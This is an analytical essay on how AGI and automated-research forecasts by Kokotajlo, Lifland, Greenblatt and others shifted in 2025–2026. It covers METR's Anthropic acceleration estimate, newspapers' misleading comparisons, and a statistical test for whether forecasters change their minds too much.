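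Suppose he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025. Once the year passed without it, his median would move to the date when his old curve reached 55%. If the curve was rising by 20 points a year then, the extra 5 points would add three months. With a 5% chance for 2025, the median would move by about six weeks. Even a constant hazard would move it by only 12 months, and that would have required a 24% chance of AGI in 2025. So passing time probably accounts for less than a tenth of the move, and could hardly account for more than a third.

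Most of the rest comes from Kokotajlo's statements that year. In February he moved his forecast to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He suspected he found it convincing because the returns from training ever larger models had seemed to slow. By August his forecast was the end of 2029. In November he said "around 2030", because events were moving somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

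The method also changed. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had, largely because of the assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than a year between November and January, so he clearly didn't copy the model's shift. But Lifland had already moved his forecast from 2033 to 2035 in November because of the new model's early results, and Kokotajlo may also have taken some of them into account.

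The older forecasts don't all answer the same question. The project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts starts at 2070 in 2018 and falls to 2027 by late 2022. The 2070 figure is a guess based on a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 forecast was about a "point of no return", and the November 2023 forecast was about automating 99% of remote jobs. He certainly came to expect AGI much sooner, but some of the changes in the forecast dates could come from the wording of the question.

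### What the newspapers compared

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the people behind *AI 2027* had postponed their prediction. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo really had moved later, but the articles measured the move by comparing his old mode with new figures of a different kind. For his AGI forecast, the choice of statistic makes this much difference:

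| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Mode with median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |

The AI Futures Project found that *The Washington Post* had made the comparison in the last row. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had also compared the old mode with the date that the new model gives when every input is at its median. The website showed Lifland's inputs by default, but the four papers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. They had therefore compared different statistics, methods and forecasters, and reported the whole difference as a change of mind.

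The project accepted some of the blame, since it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explained that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that the team had kept 2027 because it was still his mode "and because it would be annoying to change". It suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a 20% chance of being too slow.

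### The updates of April and August 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts then moved earlier three times in a year. The April and August updates centred on the Automated Coder and the November update on the Superhuman AI Researcher, so it helps to keep the milestones in separate columns:

| Forecast made in | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Median late 2029 | – | Median December 2030 |
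| April 2026 | Median mid-2028 | – | Median around mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | Median November 2027 | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | – | Likely during 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 (all authors) |

The "November 2027" date given in August was for automating coding. The "2027" date given in November was for automating research as a whole, which Kokotajlo had expected about a year after coding. Someone who compared only the dates might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

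According to the AI Futures Project, the main evidence in April was METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland changed his to 4.5 months and moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. Another part came from METR's revised test, which showed a faster trend than the old one. This second part reflects better measurement of progress that had mostly already happened.

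Kokotajlo also cut the length of the tasks he assumed an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years of a person's work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings in task length, which at four months each comes to a little over six months. On this simple reckoning, more than a third of his move of roughly 17 months came from a changed judgment about how hard the milestone is, while its definition stayed the same.

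Another reason was that the world seemed to be moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would bring the Automated Coder in 2028. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI was then speeding up programming work by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. A reply on the blog pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections. Revenue is a closer measure of real usefulness than benchmark scores are, though it doesn't directly measure research speed.

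The August revision was smaller but harder to interpret, because the AI Futures Project changed both its methods and its assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about seven months earlier, and Lifland's moved about six months earlier, to January 2030. The project had added methods based on coding speed-up and revenue, and its forecasts now assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, but the new condition alone would raise the probabilities given by any who had allowed for a slowdown.

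Halstead also published his first forecast in August. His median of January 2029 was almost exactly halfway between the other two, so adding it left the average of the medians about the same. If he had agreed with Lifland, the average date would have been about four months later, even though no one had changed their mind.

### Filtering the simulated futures

The November revision is easier to explain. The milestone was the same as in August, both forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown, and Kokotajlo took part in both. Less than three months had passed, and that time alone could only have moved his date later. Nearly all of the change must therefore have come from new evidence and how the group used it.

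The main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. That figure is consistent with using the 80% as an exponent, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.

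They then kept only their model's simulated futures in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. Each future starts from a different random set of inputs, so this filter applies Bayes' rule by removing most of the inputs that rarely lead to the observed speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the futures had a speed-up of 1.7 or more by then, so the filter removed almost all the futures behind his August forecast. In the remaining futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

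Adding a second estimate, of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, moved the forecast date later because it implied a slower rise to November's level than most of the remaining futures had.

An example with invented assumptions illustrates the effect. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially and that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when the speed-up reaches 5.

| Speed-up in May | Speed-up in November | Doubling time | Speed-up reaches 5 |
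|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 6 months | July 2028 |

Raising the May figure from 1.1 to 1.2 delays the forecast date by three months. If the November figure were 1.4 instead of 1.7, as in the last row, the date would be a year later, partly because the speed-up would have further to go but mostly because it would be growing more slowly.

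There is a problem with any filter that keeps so little. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either an unlikely future has come about or the model is wrong. Suppose the group had been 90% sure of the model, and that some unknown better model would have given the observed speed-up a 30% chance. Afterwards they should be only 55% sure of the original one. Lifland and colleagues did look for mistakes in their model, without reaching firm conclusions, and they compared the filtered result with several simpler extrapolations:

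| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Filtered model, November estimate only | February 2027 |

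The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data about one company, Anthropic. A mistake about its pace would bias several of them in the same direction. Most of the simple extrapolations also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates would be too late if it happens.

### Objections to the evidence

METR itself was cautious. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, and METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research.

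People also disagree about whether the faster pace will last. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and ordinary progress otherwise. He thinks only the unreleased models rule out that reading. This matters for a forecast because a single jump brings AGI closer by a fixed amount, while a lasting change of pace brings it closer every month.

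The next dispute is over how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) what a doubling would require. Because progress depends on computing power for training as well as on algorithms, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend in turn on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas having already been found, Cotra arrives at about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

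Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this implausible. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings and used a sevenfold speed-up for labour. But on the same kind of model, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically answered 40% of staff or 30% of computing power, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

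The survey suggests the polls are inflated, although it probably exaggerates the gap. OpenAI asked what people would give up to have its latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave them. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3.

Tadepalli's other explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but didn't rule this out, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would still leave a factor of 2 / 1.24, or 1.6, to explain. For experiment compute to matter as much as AI, as Tadepalli expects, it would have to contribute a factor of about 1.4, which means it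 would have to have grown faster still. This objection therefore seems more likely to lower the 1.7 estimate than to refute it, though the sketch above suggests that even a lower figure could move the date by months.

The last objection concerns TED-AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings support the group's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher much better than they support the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which also depends on how quickly AI would then improve in other fields.

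Mowshowitz complains instead that people changed their forecasts too late. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, and its staff had been warning of fast progress for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show. This is an informal version of the averaging rule, under which news that a forecaster fully expected should not change the forecast.

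Tadepalli thinks people's updates have been suspiciously lopsided. But large moves towards shorter timelines can be consistent with the rule if the news behind them was unlikely enough. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR found, and would raise their probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60% if it was found. If it was not found, they should lower that probability to 18.3%. The 4% chance of a 40-point rise then balances the 96% chance of a 1.7-point fall. A forecaster who would make the same rise but would not lower their estimate at all otherwise would be breaking the rule.

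### Other revisions in 2025 and 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved the other way in 2025. Greenblatt's median for the full automation of AI research and development went from about January 2032 to January 2034 during the year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives enough figures to separate out the calendar, if we assume a 2% chance of arrival in the first eight months of 2025:

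| Full automation by the start of | January 2025 | Calendar only | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 23.5% | 15% |
| 2033 | 50% | 49% | 45% |

Passing time accounts for 1.5 of the 10 points lost for 2029 and 1 of the 5 lost for 2033. New evidence accounts for the rest. The length of software task that AI could complete had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Greenblatt still moved his forecast later because he had thought there was a reasonable chance of much faster progress, with AI handling eight-hour tasks by August, and that didn't happen.

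Greenblatt's starting forecast is also uncertain. In August, Greenblatt recalled having given a 50% chance by the start of 2033, but on another occasion recalled a median of January 2032. That one-year discrepancy is half as large as the whole revision. Forecasters need to write down their probabilities at the time to know how much their forecasts have moved.

In 2026 Greenblatt began to expect faster AI progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI could handle work about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. Greenblatt had expected only four times as long. At the doubling time of 170 days that Greenblatt had forecast, the difference amounts to more than a year's progress, though only on tasks of this kind.

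Other forecasters changed their dates sharply in November. Nextgov/FCW, in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026), reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason. Because both forecasts moved earlier, passing time can't explain either change.

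In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That is still much later than the other dates, but in 2023 Erdil's median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. The milestones differ, so the 23-year gap doesn't show exactly how much Erdil's view changed, but the different definitions are very unlikely to explain all of it.

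Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If we treat this and full automation as one milestone, the annual hazard is about 10% until 2029 and 4% from then until 2040. On that reading, Erdil takes the possibility of very fast progress seriously but would become much more sceptical of it if it hadn't happened within about two years.

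### Do forecasters change their minds too much?

Kokotajlo's forecast went later for a year and then earlier for a year, which can look like indecision. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast would have been. It compares how far a probability has moved with how much uncertainty the movement has removed. If π₀, π₁, …, πₙ are the successive probabilities that someone gives to the same event, then

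movement = (π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + … + (πₙ − πₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = π₀(1 − π₀) − πₙ(1 − πₙ)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates consistently, movement (the squared change in probability) equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. For example, the forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving in the coming year has an expected movement over that year of 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.056², or 0.028. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero if AGI arrives and to 0.247 if it doesn't, so the average reduction is also 0.028.

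The equality follows from the averaging rule, and it implies that someone who swings back and forth without becoming more certain is, on average, moving too much. From the first forecast to the answer, the expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. A single forecaster can exceed this by chance, so Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement would be too much to attribute to chance. A consistent forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07, and simulations suggest that the true 5% threshold is nearer 1.31.

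We can apply this roughly to Kokotajlo's chance of AGI before 2028. His January 2025 median implies about 50%. His early 2026 curve gave 28% by January 2029, so perhaps 15% by January 2028. For November 2026 we use 60%, from the upper part of the group's range. The movement is 0.35² + 0.45², or about 0.33, while the uncertainty has hardly fallen, from 0.25 to 0.24. If he updates consistently from here, we should expect another 0.24 of movement on average before the question is settled, for a total of 0.57. That is more than twice the 0.25 expected at the start, but far below the limit of 1.31, which would take about eight swings of 40 points to reach.

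So the test can't show whether Kokotajlo changed his mind too much, and with one forecaster and one question it will rarely show that anyone did. Nor can it show that a single forecaster moved too little, because a consistent forecaster may also move little after receiving little news.

The test needs a probability for one fixed event, such as AGI before 2028, so it doesn't work for median dates. If someone puts 51% on 2030 and 49% on 2060, shifting two points from 2030 to 2060 moves their median by 30 years but adds only 0.0004 to the movement. Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar result for averages, which can swing back and forth any number of times without breaking any rule, because quantities such as dates have no fixed scale.

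This test is much more powerful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very short-term noise.

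*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A forecaster who adjusts an AGI date after every benchmark result is probably making the first error. Whether November's forecasters made either error depends on how strong METR's evidence was, and most of that evidence is still redacted.
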